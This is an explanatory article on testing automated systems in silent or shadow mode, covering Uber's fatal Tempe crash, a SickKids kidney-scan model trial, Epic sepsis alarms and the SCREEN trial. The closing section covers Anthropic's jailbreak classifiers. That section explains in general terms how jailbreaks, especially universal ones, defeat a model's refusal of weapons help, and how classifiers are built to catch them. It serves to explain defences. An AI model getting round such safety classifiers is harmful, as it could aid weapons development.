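NTSB cites research showing that people monitoring an automated system are worse at detecting its failures when it rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators and could have measured how often they looked away, but its supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber did identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, and dismissed nine of them. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

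The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it cited included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### How close this was to shadow mode

For one second, the car's behavior resembled shadow mode, though Uber didn't use that term. The software had identified a hazard, and the car recorded this but withheld the braking. Uber's motive was also similar, since it wanted to keep false alarms from causing trouble on the road.

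In Tesla's shadow mode, a person drives, and someone who is already steering and using the pedals is more likely to be watching the road than someone with nothing to do. But in Tempe, Uber's software controlled the steering, speed and ordinary braking, with only its strongest response suppressed, and it drove the car towards Herzberg at 43 mph.

In that respect it was more like a live chatbot with its safety filter in observe-only mode. The chatbot keeps answering users, and any protection has to come from somewhere else. Uber's system suppressed braking for only a second at a time, but that second was most of the time left before the impact.

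### Replaying the crash with the brakes on

Since City Safety had recorded nothing, Volvo had to simulate what it would have done. Its engineers used the car's known position and speed and ran 20 simulations, varying Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle based on video from the car. They assumed the driver did nothing. City Safety would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the 20 runs the car missed her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

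Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possible movements, and nobody knows how likely each one was, so the 17 successes don't mean she had an 85% chance of surviving. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The assumption about her walking matters a great deal, because in the successful runs the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. The video shows her looking over her shoulder at the car about a second before the impact. If hard braking had startled her into stopping, she might have stayed in the car's path.

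NTSB says City Safety could slow the car by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. Slowing from about 43 mph to below 10 mph requires a reduction of more than about 33 mph, and NTSB doesn't explain the discrepancy in its report.

Physical tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology. That car avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph, somewhat below the Uber car's speed.

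Uber ran its own replay, feeding the sensor data from the crash to software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Stopping from there would take a deceleration of only about 2.5 m/s², well short of emergency braking, so this result depends much less on what Herzberg did next. But Uber had changed the software after studying this crash, so the replay is weak evidence of how it would handle another unusual pedestrian. The changes included keeping an object's earlier positions when its class changed and allowing for people crossing outside crosswalks.

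### One detection and no rate

The Tempe log shows that Uber's software, in one case, detected a real hazard and withheld its response. Investigators examined that moment because someone had died. They could work back from the death to the trigger that came before it, as in the Raine lawsuit over a chatbot user's death, but nobody investigates a suppressed response when no one is hurt.

The NTSB's figures for the fleet count crashes and incidents, but not the number of times action suppression began. Without that number, the log of one crash can't show whether Uber was right that its software raised far too many false alarms. Uber was right if suppression had begun 10,000 times and Herzberg was the only real hazard. But if it had begun 20 times and half the hazards were real, the software was good at recognising emergencies, and alert operators or luck had prevented other collisions.

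Uber told operators to tag errors and near misses on a tablet, but the software gave no alert when it began suppressing braking. An operator who saw a hazard pass had no way of knowing that the software had withheld braking, so operators couldn't record this in their notes.

Uber did keep other statistics. For *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, Anand obtained a performance report covering a week in March 2017, a year before the crash. It gave the miles between human interventions and between "bad experiences", which included braking too hard. The cars averaged 2 miles between bad experiences on one Arizona route and 7 on another. If Uber still used this measure in 2018, suppressing a real alarm would have improved the score as much as suppressing a false one, provided nobody got hurt.

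Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but that experience was little help either. Even if all those trips had been independent and free of deaths, the rule of three would have excluded only a rate above one death in about 17,000 trips.

To calculate a useful rate, Uber would have had to search its recordings for every suppression, label each hazard as real or false, note how it ended and divide the totals by the distance driven. It would also have had to review ordinary driving for hazards that the software missed. If the software's last reclassification of Herzberg had come a little over a second later, the log would have contained no emergency, and she would have been one of those missed hazards.

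After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in stages, testing the effect as it went, and then removed it. It told the NTSB that this hadn't led to more hard braking from false alarms. By then, though, Uber had also changed how the software predicted people's paths, and was testing its cars on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. They might still have braked needlessly at the 45 mph they were allowed in Tempe.

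## A silent trial of a kidney-scan model at a Toronto hospital

In 2020, researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto logged a model's prediction for every scan and later added what had happened to each child. Uber would have needed this kind of record to judge its braking rule. The model had done well in earlier tests, but its predictions in the clinic were worthless, mainly because the image file format had changed.

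The model analyzes ultrasound scans of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. *Rethinking the Diagnostic Paradigm for Pediatric Kidney Abnormalities* (Weaver, 2026) reports that it affects about 4.5% of pregnancies. *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis* (Khondker, Hua and colleagues, 2025) notes that more than 80% of children whose swelling shows up before birth never need surgery, but it's hard to tell early on which ones will. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years. They may also order a nuclear scan, which exposes the child to radiation and requires a catheter and a needle in a vein.

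In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model meant to shorten the wait. It uses two images of a kidney, one lengthwise and one crosswise, to estimate the probability of an obstruction that will need surgery. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation to relieve the obstruction.

### From 0.90 to 0.50

The researchers had 1,643 scans from 294 children and set aside a random fifth of them to test the model. From August to December 2020, they ran it silently on new patients, and a research team separate from the children's clinicians recorded the predictions. The team later looked up which children had undergone surgery.

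The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a clinic needs one to decide which children to worry about. The team chose its threshold to aim for 90% sensitivity, the medical term for recall, because it considered a missed obstruction especially harmful. Specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that the model correctly classifies as unobstructed, or one minus the false positive rate.

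The model's AUROC was 0.90 on the scans set aside for testing, but 0.50 in the silent trial, which used 523 scans from 150 children. Sensitivity in the trial was 100% and specificity was 0%, so the model had classified every kidney as obstructed.

The reported 95% range for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the model gave nearly every scan the same score. Random scores would also give an AUROC of about 0.50, but with this many scans the range would be roughly 0.44 to 0.56.

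### The search for the cause

Kwong and colleagues noticed that the children in the silent trial were younger than those in the original data, 35 weeks old on average instead of 61. The right kidney accounted for 42% of the obstructed scans, up from 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment.

The team first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs, which raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Setting every age to zero gave 0.57, and setting every side to zero gave 0.54. The model still flagged almost everything.

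The researchers then looked at the files and found that the original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some processed and some not. Putting the new images through the same processing steps hadn't helped, but saving the results as JPEGs and loading them again raised the AUROC to 0.85. Without age and side as inputs, the AUROC was 0.84, so those two contributed almost nothing.

| Model | Test data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
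|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Scans set aside from the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, images converted | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Same, retrained on both datasets | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The paper doesn't explain why the format mattered so much. JPEG compression discards fine detail that PNG keeps, and the model may have come to depend on the traces this leaves. The software may also have read brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 for PNGs and 0 to 255 for JPEGs. A model trained on JPEGs would then receive every PNG as an almost black image. This would fit the near-identical scores better, but it's speculation.

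The 0.91 in the second silent trial, on 711 scans from 202 children, reflects both the file conversion and retraining on the scans from the first trial. The repaired model still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys. Its precision was about 20%, lower than the 26% the broken model had achieved in the first trial by flagging everything, because obstructed kidneys made up 26% of the scans in the first trial and only 11% in the second. Comparing the two trials by precision alone would wrongly suggest that the repair had made the model worse.

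The team also checked whether the repaired model worked equally well for different groups of children. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group that had any obstructed kidneys. It was 100% for girls, but that figure comes from six scans, and a model with a true sensitivity of about 61% would have a 5% chance of getting all six right. Specificity varied more. The paper reports that it exceeded 50% in all groups, but its table gives 48% for children with swelling on the left side.

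### Faults that only live data contain

The offline test couldn't have revealed the format problem because its scans came from the same collection as the training scans. Splitting a collection at random gives both parts the same file format and any other quirks of the collection process. A test set ten times larger, drawn from the same collection, would have measured the 0.90 more precisely but still missed the problem.

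An engineer could still have found the fault without a five-month trial by running a few files from the clinic through the model and noticing that the scores were all alike. Other teams have found similar faults offline. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of predicting deaths in intensive care, describes software that filled in missing values differently during training and afterwards, which changed the AUROC on one dataset by 0.13. The researchers found this and several other faults by checking the pipeline's files, none of which had produced an error message. But a silent trial sends real data along the real route, so it can expose a fault that nobody thought to check for.

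Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, separated faults of this kind from real changes in patients and their care. Their model predicted which patients at a Michigan hospital would catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection, and ran silently on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021. The team had built it on a research database that receives records a day to a week late, but the live version needed a faster data feed. Once the records for those stays had reached the research database, the team could use them to score the same patients again. Any difference between the two sets of scores had to come from the data pipeline, because the patients were the same.

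The AUROC fell from 0.778 the year before to 0.767, which is within sampling error. The Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, rose more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189. Most of the decline in performance came from the pipeline, not from changes in patients or care, even though the comparison spanned the pandemic. For example, a nurse can enter a temperature reading late and backdate it, so the research database shows the reading as available before the live model had it.

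Silent running can also reveal that software is unreliable. *P-WIN deployment* describes a 90-day silent run in a children's intensive care unit, during which some of the software's requests for patient data failed. Not every run reveals a fault. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model's results over six months in 2024 were consistent with the offline test.

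### Surgery as the label

The Toronto figures from 2020 come from an early version of the model. *The Hydronephrosis Severity Index guides paediatric antenatal hydronephrosis management* (Erdman, Rickard and colleagues, 2024) reported an AUROC above 0.90 and a specificity above 70% on 202 SickKids patients, probably the children from the second silent trial. At three other hospitals the AUROC was at least 0.90, but sensitivity was as low as about 80% and specificity as low as about 50%.

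All these results depend on treating the surgeon's decision as correct. Surgeons can disagree about when to operate, and parents' wishes matter too. Khondker and colleagues compared groups of patients and found that 12% had surgery in Toronto, 5% at Stanford and 67% in Philadelphia. They suggest that the gap comes partly from how each hospital's patients entered the dataset and partly from different reasons for operating. If a surgeon operates on a kidney that would have recovered, a model that correctly predicted recovery is marked wrong, just as Tesla's software is when it disagrees with a careless driver. No one can observe how that kidney would have done without the operation.

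Doctors may follow these children for several years, but the paper on the silent trial came out two years after the trial began, so some children whom the team counted as unobstructed may have needed surgery later.

### What clinicians do with a prediction

Because doctors don't see the model's predictions in a silent trial, the trial can't show how they would use them. A doctor might ignore the model or trust it too much, for example by ordering nuclear scans for the half of unobstructed kidneys that it flags. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that tracking a model's accuracy therefore can't replace measuring its effect on patients. A model may stay just as accurate but stop helping because staff no longer act on its alerts.

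The Toronto model seems to have influenced care even while its predictions were supposed to be hidden. Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner who leads the hydronephrosis clinic, also oversees the model and is one of the paper's authors. During the silent phase, she found she could anticipate how it would classify a scan. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, the share of children with hydronephrosis she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58% over three years. Her colleagues call this "induced belief revision" and attribute it to her repeated exposure to the model.

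The figures come from one clinician, with no comparison group. SickKids says she made no other changes to her practice, but her habits could have shifted for many reasons over three years. The figures also don't show whether the children who skipped the scan were the ones who didn't need it. Still, the case shows how a silent trial can influence care. The team has since suggested limiting how much a clinician sees of a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the care.

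SickKids has planned a trial in which clinicians do see the prediction. The trial aims to enrol 322 children aged up to two years, according to its registry entry, which the website Syfrah (2026) reproduces. A clinician first drafts a plan, then sees the model's prediction and may revise the plan. A second expert, who doesn't know whether the model changed the plan, makes the final decision. As of May 2026, the entry listed a planned start in August 2026 and a planned end in January 2027.

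The main result will be the share of plans that clinicians revise. This will fill part of the gap that the silent trial left, but it won't show whether children do better, because the second expert is there to keep the children's care the same. A prediction could still affect a child's treatment through the first clinician's arguments, since the two clinicians discuss the draft plan.

### Consent

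The hospital's ethics review approved the 2020 trial without requiring written consent from parents. Khondker and colleagues later reused scans from the silent trial under a waiver of consent, on the grounds that the data no longer identified the children.

The usual argument for such waivers is that hidden predictions don't change care, so the main risk is to privacy. SickKids reduced that risk by running the program on a local computer that sent no patient data over the internet. Waivers also have a scientific justification, because a silent trial should test the model on whoever comes to the clinic, and families who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

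Rickard's experience weakens the first argument, because it suggests that care did change. Researchers also need to decide what to do if the hidden model flags a child whom the doctors are about to discharge. In the first Toronto trial they'd have been right to ignore the flag, since the model flagged everyone. The answer is less obvious with a model that catches 97% of obstructions, even though most of its warnings are false. A hospital could set rules beforehand for when researchers must speak up. It could also tell families about the trial and let them opt out.

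Kwong and colleagues surveyed families, and 68% of the 44 respondents supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others worried that it would replace their contact with a doctor. But the survey asked about AI that helps with treatment, so we can infer little from it about whether parents mind a hospital using their children's scans in a silent trial. SickKids says it is making informed consent a priority for the trial in which clinicians see the predictions.

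### Silent trials today

The SickKids team examined more than most silent trials do. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health*, found that the 75 trials it covered overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUROC, precision and recall. Far fewer checked the model's output against the patients' actual clinical condition, and those that did varied in thoroughness. Researchers also gave less attention to how staff would work with the model and to the views of the people it would affect.

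*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a recent silent trial of a system that reads clinical notes and grades certain side effects of treatment. The system ran on 884 notes from May to July 2025. Human reviewers checked its grades and agreed with them on 62% of the notes. The system performed worse than it had on past records, which the researchers attributed to changes in the patients and in how doctors wrote their notes.

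Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is an international group trying to write guidelines for silent trials, which still lack them. It argues that each hospital should test a model because good results elsewhere don't show how it will perform with local patients, equipment and routines. Melissa McCradden, the project's lead, and colleagues add that a local silent trial lets a hospital choose its own threshold, check for unfairness among its own patients and see whether the model fits into the working day. McCradden and several other project members also worked on the Toronto trial, so the project isn't a neutral judge of the method. But that trial strongly supports their argument, because the model failed on new scans even at the hospital that had built it.

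Regulatory approval doesn't mean that an AI device has been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers examined 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States and found that only three had been. McCradden told Adelaide University that she would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

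A small hospital would struggle to run a silent trial well. Kwong and colleagues say one needs enough patients, staff who understand AI, secure data storage and someone to secure funding. A shortage of patients would be the hardest problem to fix. At the 5% surgery rate in the Stanford data, 100 children would include about five who needed an operation, which is far too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 95% from one of 75%. Even a trial that small would catch a failure like Toronto's, though, because it would be obvious within a few days if a model was flagging every child.

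## Sepsis alarms and the treatment that changes the outcome

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that American hospitals treat about 1.7 million adults for it each year, and cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, which any hospital has. Recognising it in time is harder, because the early signs, such as fast breathing and confusion, have many other causes. Hospitals therefore run software that continuously scans patients' records and alerts staff to anyone who seems at risk.

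These alarms are harder to evaluate than the Toronto kidney model. A child flagged by that model might wait months for an operation, but staff can start treating sepsis within the hour. Their actions affect both the alarm's input data and the outcome researchers use to judge it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, a score of 6 or more triggers an alert.

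*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Ötles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The AUROC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, and 843 of these were sepsis cases, a precision of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its recall was 33%. Alerts for most of the 843 would have been little use, because all but 183 of those patients got antibiotics promptly anyway. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

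Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two sets of figures to Epic's definition of sepsis. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. Epic had therefore trained its model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh considered this definition less useful for hospitals and patients, though he didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong.

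### An alarm that echoes the doctor

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so the patient's score rises at 2:15. At 3:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The log contains a correct prediction made 45 minutes ahead, but the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this *label leakage*.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how accurate the Epic model was without such help. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps doctors judge how ill a patient is) as a sign that clinicians had begun to act, and recalculated the results without the later scores. In 85% of the sepsis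 cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, precision is about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so staff would have done about as well by picking patients at random.

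Leakage explains only part of the decline, because the model also has less data early in a stay. To separate the two effects, the team built a simpler model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before treatment. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so more than half of that decline may have come from the earlier cut-off alone. Orders are also an imperfect sign that doctors suspect sepsis, since they test lactate for other reasons. Neither caveat makes the model useful as an early warning.

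Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations using the same model in different workflows had published evidence that it helped patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) mentions one such result, a small randomised project at a single centre in which patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital. An accuracy study can't rule out such a benefit, because an alert might prompt a nurse to recheck a patient whom the doctor already suspects of having sepsis but hasn't yet treated.

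### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems.

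The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 counting only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate, so the new version depends far less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. It still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. That threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely use another hospital's threshold.

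The 60% also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, the excluded patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers recall there from 60% to about 42%.

### When treatment removes the evidence

A live alarm can change the outcome that researchers use to judge it. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate under usual care, and an alarm flags all of them. Staff respond with early treatment, which keeps 40 of them from deteriorating. The log then shows 60 correct alarms and 40 apparent errors, although all 100 alarms were correct. If treatment had worked for 80 patients, the log would show only 20 correct alarms, and if staff had ignored every alert, it would show 100.

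Real alarms also flag patients who were never going to deteriorate. Adding 100 of those gives the following figures:

| | Alarm hidden | Alarm shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged and didn't deteriorate | 100 | 140 |
| Apparent precision | 50% | 30% |

A manager who saw precision drop from 50% to 30% after launch might switch the alarm off, even though it was saving 40 patients. The 140 apparent errors include both patients who recovered because of early antibiotics and patients who only ever had a mild infection, and nothing in the log distinguishes the two groups.

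Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) demonstrated the effect by simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They took a published hospital model, assumed clinicians treated some of the patients it flagged, and changed the outcome for those whom treatment would have saved. The measured AUROC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's predictions hadn't changed.

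They also propose a correction that adds the prevented cases back in. In the example, true precision is the observed 60/200 plus the prevented 40/200, or 50%. But the log doesn't record which cases were prevented, so researchers have to estimate the 40 from how much the alarm increased treatment and how well the treatment works. They must account for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and they can't fully test whether they have.

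Treatment can also bias the figures in the alarm's favour. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues identified sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition by looking for organ dysfunction together with orders for a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with failing kidneys and no infection, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the new version's accuracy. It may also have biased their comparison with the old version, which by then was running silently while the new one sent the alerts. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the bias was small.

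### What hiding the alarm solves

In a silent trial, staff can't respond to the alarm, so it can't affect the label in either direction. The 2021 evaluation of Epic's model had much the same advantage because, as Kamran and colleagues note, it left out stays in which the model could have alerted staff.

Usual care still changes outcomes when the alarm is silent. Suppose 130 patients would deteriorate if nobody treated them, and doctors working without the alarm save 30. A silent alarm that flagged all 130 would appear to be wrong about those 30. This matters little to a hospital deciding whether to install the alarm, since the doctors didn't need help with those patients. It matters more when the hospital compares years or sites, because the same alarm will seem less accurate when or where doctors are better at spotting sepsis.

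Silent running also doesn't prevent label leakage. A hidden model still uses the doctor's orders as input, so its logged predictions can have a high AUROC even if they came too late. The hospital has to record when treatment began and discard the scores after that point, as Kamran and colleagues did. Even the time when a patient meets the formal criteria may be too late a reference point. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

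Finding out how many patients an alarm saves requires a comparison between people treated with it off and people treated with it on.

### Before and after in San Diego

The simplest comparison is between outcomes before and after an alarm goes live. Boussina and colleagues made this comparison for COMPOSER, a model that alerts nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. Among patients with sepsis, 10.3% died in hospital during the 705 days before launch and 9.5% in the 145 days after. A statistical model that accounted for earlier trends, the seasons and the severity of patients' illness predicted 11.4% for the later period. The researchers therefore estimated that the alarm had cut mortality by 1.9 percentage points and prevented 22 deaths.

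More than half of that effect comes from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Raw mortality fell by 0.8 points, which is well within chance for this number of patients. Adjustment was reasonable because the later period ran from December to April, but the result depends on the adjustment being correct. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

An alarm can also change who counts as having sepsis. If it leads staff to find milder cases, the death rate among recognised cases falls even if no lives are saved. The San Diego departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before launch and 7.9 after, while deaths stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. Winter infections could explain the extra cases, and patients' severity at onset was similar in both periods, so these counts don't refute the finding. Earlier antibiotics are a plausible mechanism for the finding,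 since patients got them sooner when nurses responded to an alert by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

A comparison group helps separate an alarm's effect from existing trends. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined records of 718,000 patients at four English NHS trusts, three of which introduced sepsis screening tools. The odds of death were 5 to 12% lower afterwards, but the reduction was significant at only two of the three trusts once the researchers allowed for existing trends.

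### Randomising who sees the alarm

A hospital can remove most of these problems by letting the software flag patients everywhere and deciding at random where staff see the alerts. In the example of 200 flagged patients, if staff saw the alerts for a random half, about 30 patients in that half would deteriorate, compared with about 50 in the other. The half whose alerts were hidden shows the alarm's true precision under usual care, 50%, and the difference between the halves shows the effect of displaying the alerts.

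If a trial randomises individual patients, a nurse who sees alerts for some of them may start to watch the others more closely, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The SCREEN trial, at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, randomised whole wards instead. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. The alarm was a simple rule rather than a trained model, and it fired when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness within 12 hours. All 45 wards began with hidden alerts. Every two months the researchers switched on the display in five more wards, in random order, until every ward had it.

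Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises medical trials, reports results for 60,055 patients. Before adjustment, in-hospital mortality within 90 days was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden ones. After adjustment for time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

The two results differ because wards switched from hidden to visible alerts as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Of the patients with visible alerts, 11.8% had Covid-19 on admission, against 5.2% of the others. Adjustment was clearly necessary, but the evidence of benefit therefore depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the pandemic. The trial did avoid the problem of milder cases, because it counted deaths among all ward patients rather than only those diagnosed with sepsis.

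Visible alerts also changed what staff did. Among flagged patients, 14.4% received fluids within 12 hours when the alert was visible, compared with 6.8% when it was hidden. More patients with visible alerts also had blood cultures and new antibiotics during their stay, which are the orders that Sepsis-3 studies use to label a case. Some of the extra treatment may have done harm, which a silent log would not show. Infections with *C. difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on, were more common with visible alerts, and more patients started dialysis or similar treatment.

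Earlier randomised trials had mixed results. Arabi and colleagues cite two intensive care trials, each with just over 400 patients, that found no benefit. Boussina and colleagues cite a trial of 142 patients that found fewer deaths. SCREEN was far larger because few ward patients die. Its designers calculated that they needed 65,250 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 3.13% to 2.46%.

Randomisation gets harder once an alarm is in routine use. Ansari and colleagues point out that clinicians come to rely on the alerts, so withholding them from a random group may put patients at risk. In 2026, Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts. The best time to randomise is therefore at launch, when nobody depends on the alarm yet and a hospital may be introducing it ward by ward anyway.

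### Monitoring after launch

Fosset and colleagues distinguish three activities that a hospital needs once a model is live. *Performance monitoring* covers the model's accuracy, the number of alerts and any drift in the data. *Clinical impact monitoring* tracks patients' outcomes to check whether an earlier benefit seems to be lasting. *Scientific evidence generation* uses trials or causal analysis to estimate the model's own effect.

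In the worked example, performance monitoring would show precision falling from 50% to 30%, which could mean either that the model had failed or that treatment was working. Clinical impact monitoring would show fewer deteriorations, which could be due to the alarm, a mild winter or a new antibiotic policy. Only a comparison with the alarm off could distinguish between these explanations. Fosset and colleagues recommend that hospitals agree in advance which warning signs from routine monitoring should lead to a formal study. This is more practical than a permanent trial, but it relies on monitoring data that the alarm may already have distorted.

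### Warnings that nobody passes on

As in the Toronto trial, researchers who run a sepsis alarm silently have to decide whether to disclose its warnings. On SCREEN's hidden-alert wards, 5,394 patients triggered the alarm, and under the protocol their doctors had to recognise sepsis in the usual way. If the trial's adjusted estimate is right, visible alerts could have prevented roughly 150 deaths among all the patients on those wards. The defence for hiding the alerts is that nobody knew this beforehand, that alerts can also cause harm, and that nurses had already charted the signs that triggered them.

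*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* discusses the duty of candour in British law in connection with AI. The duty requires openness after a patient has come to harm, but it doesn't settle whether a researcher who sees a hidden warning must interrupt a doctor before any harm occurs.

Passing on every warning would amount to switching the alarm on. With the first Epic model, that would have meant about 38 interruptions for each patient who might have benefited. A narrower rule could pass on warnings only for patients with very high scores and no sign of treatment, and have an independent clinician check the chart before anyone calls the ward. The researchers would have to count those patients separately, since the alarm would have affected their care. Someone would also have to read the log as it came in, while there was still time to help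 the patient.

The case for disclosure is much stronger when the alarm itself is the danger. If a silent evaluation finds that a product misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, and other hospitals are using it live, their patients may be at risk. Telling those hospitals would not harm the research. Epic's model had been on the market for about three years before the Michigan evaluation appeared in 2021, and hundreds of hospitals were using it by then.

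## Anthropic's jailbreak filter run in shadow on live traffic

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began running a new safety filter in shadow mode on live conversations. Like a hidden sepsis alarm, the filter scored each case and changed nothing. But some chatbot users try very hard to get past a filter, which patients don't do with a sepsis alarm.

The filter is one of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for such help, but jailbreaks can defeat that training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) is mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a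 right one, so a jailbreak that works only now and then is much less useful.

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the research, explains that the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of harmless and harmful conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these conversations. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

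### A cheap check and an expensive one

The 2025 version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version in which a classifier reads the prompt and answer together, because an answer can look harmless without its prompt. Checking every exchange this way would have cost even more, so the researchers split the work into two stages.

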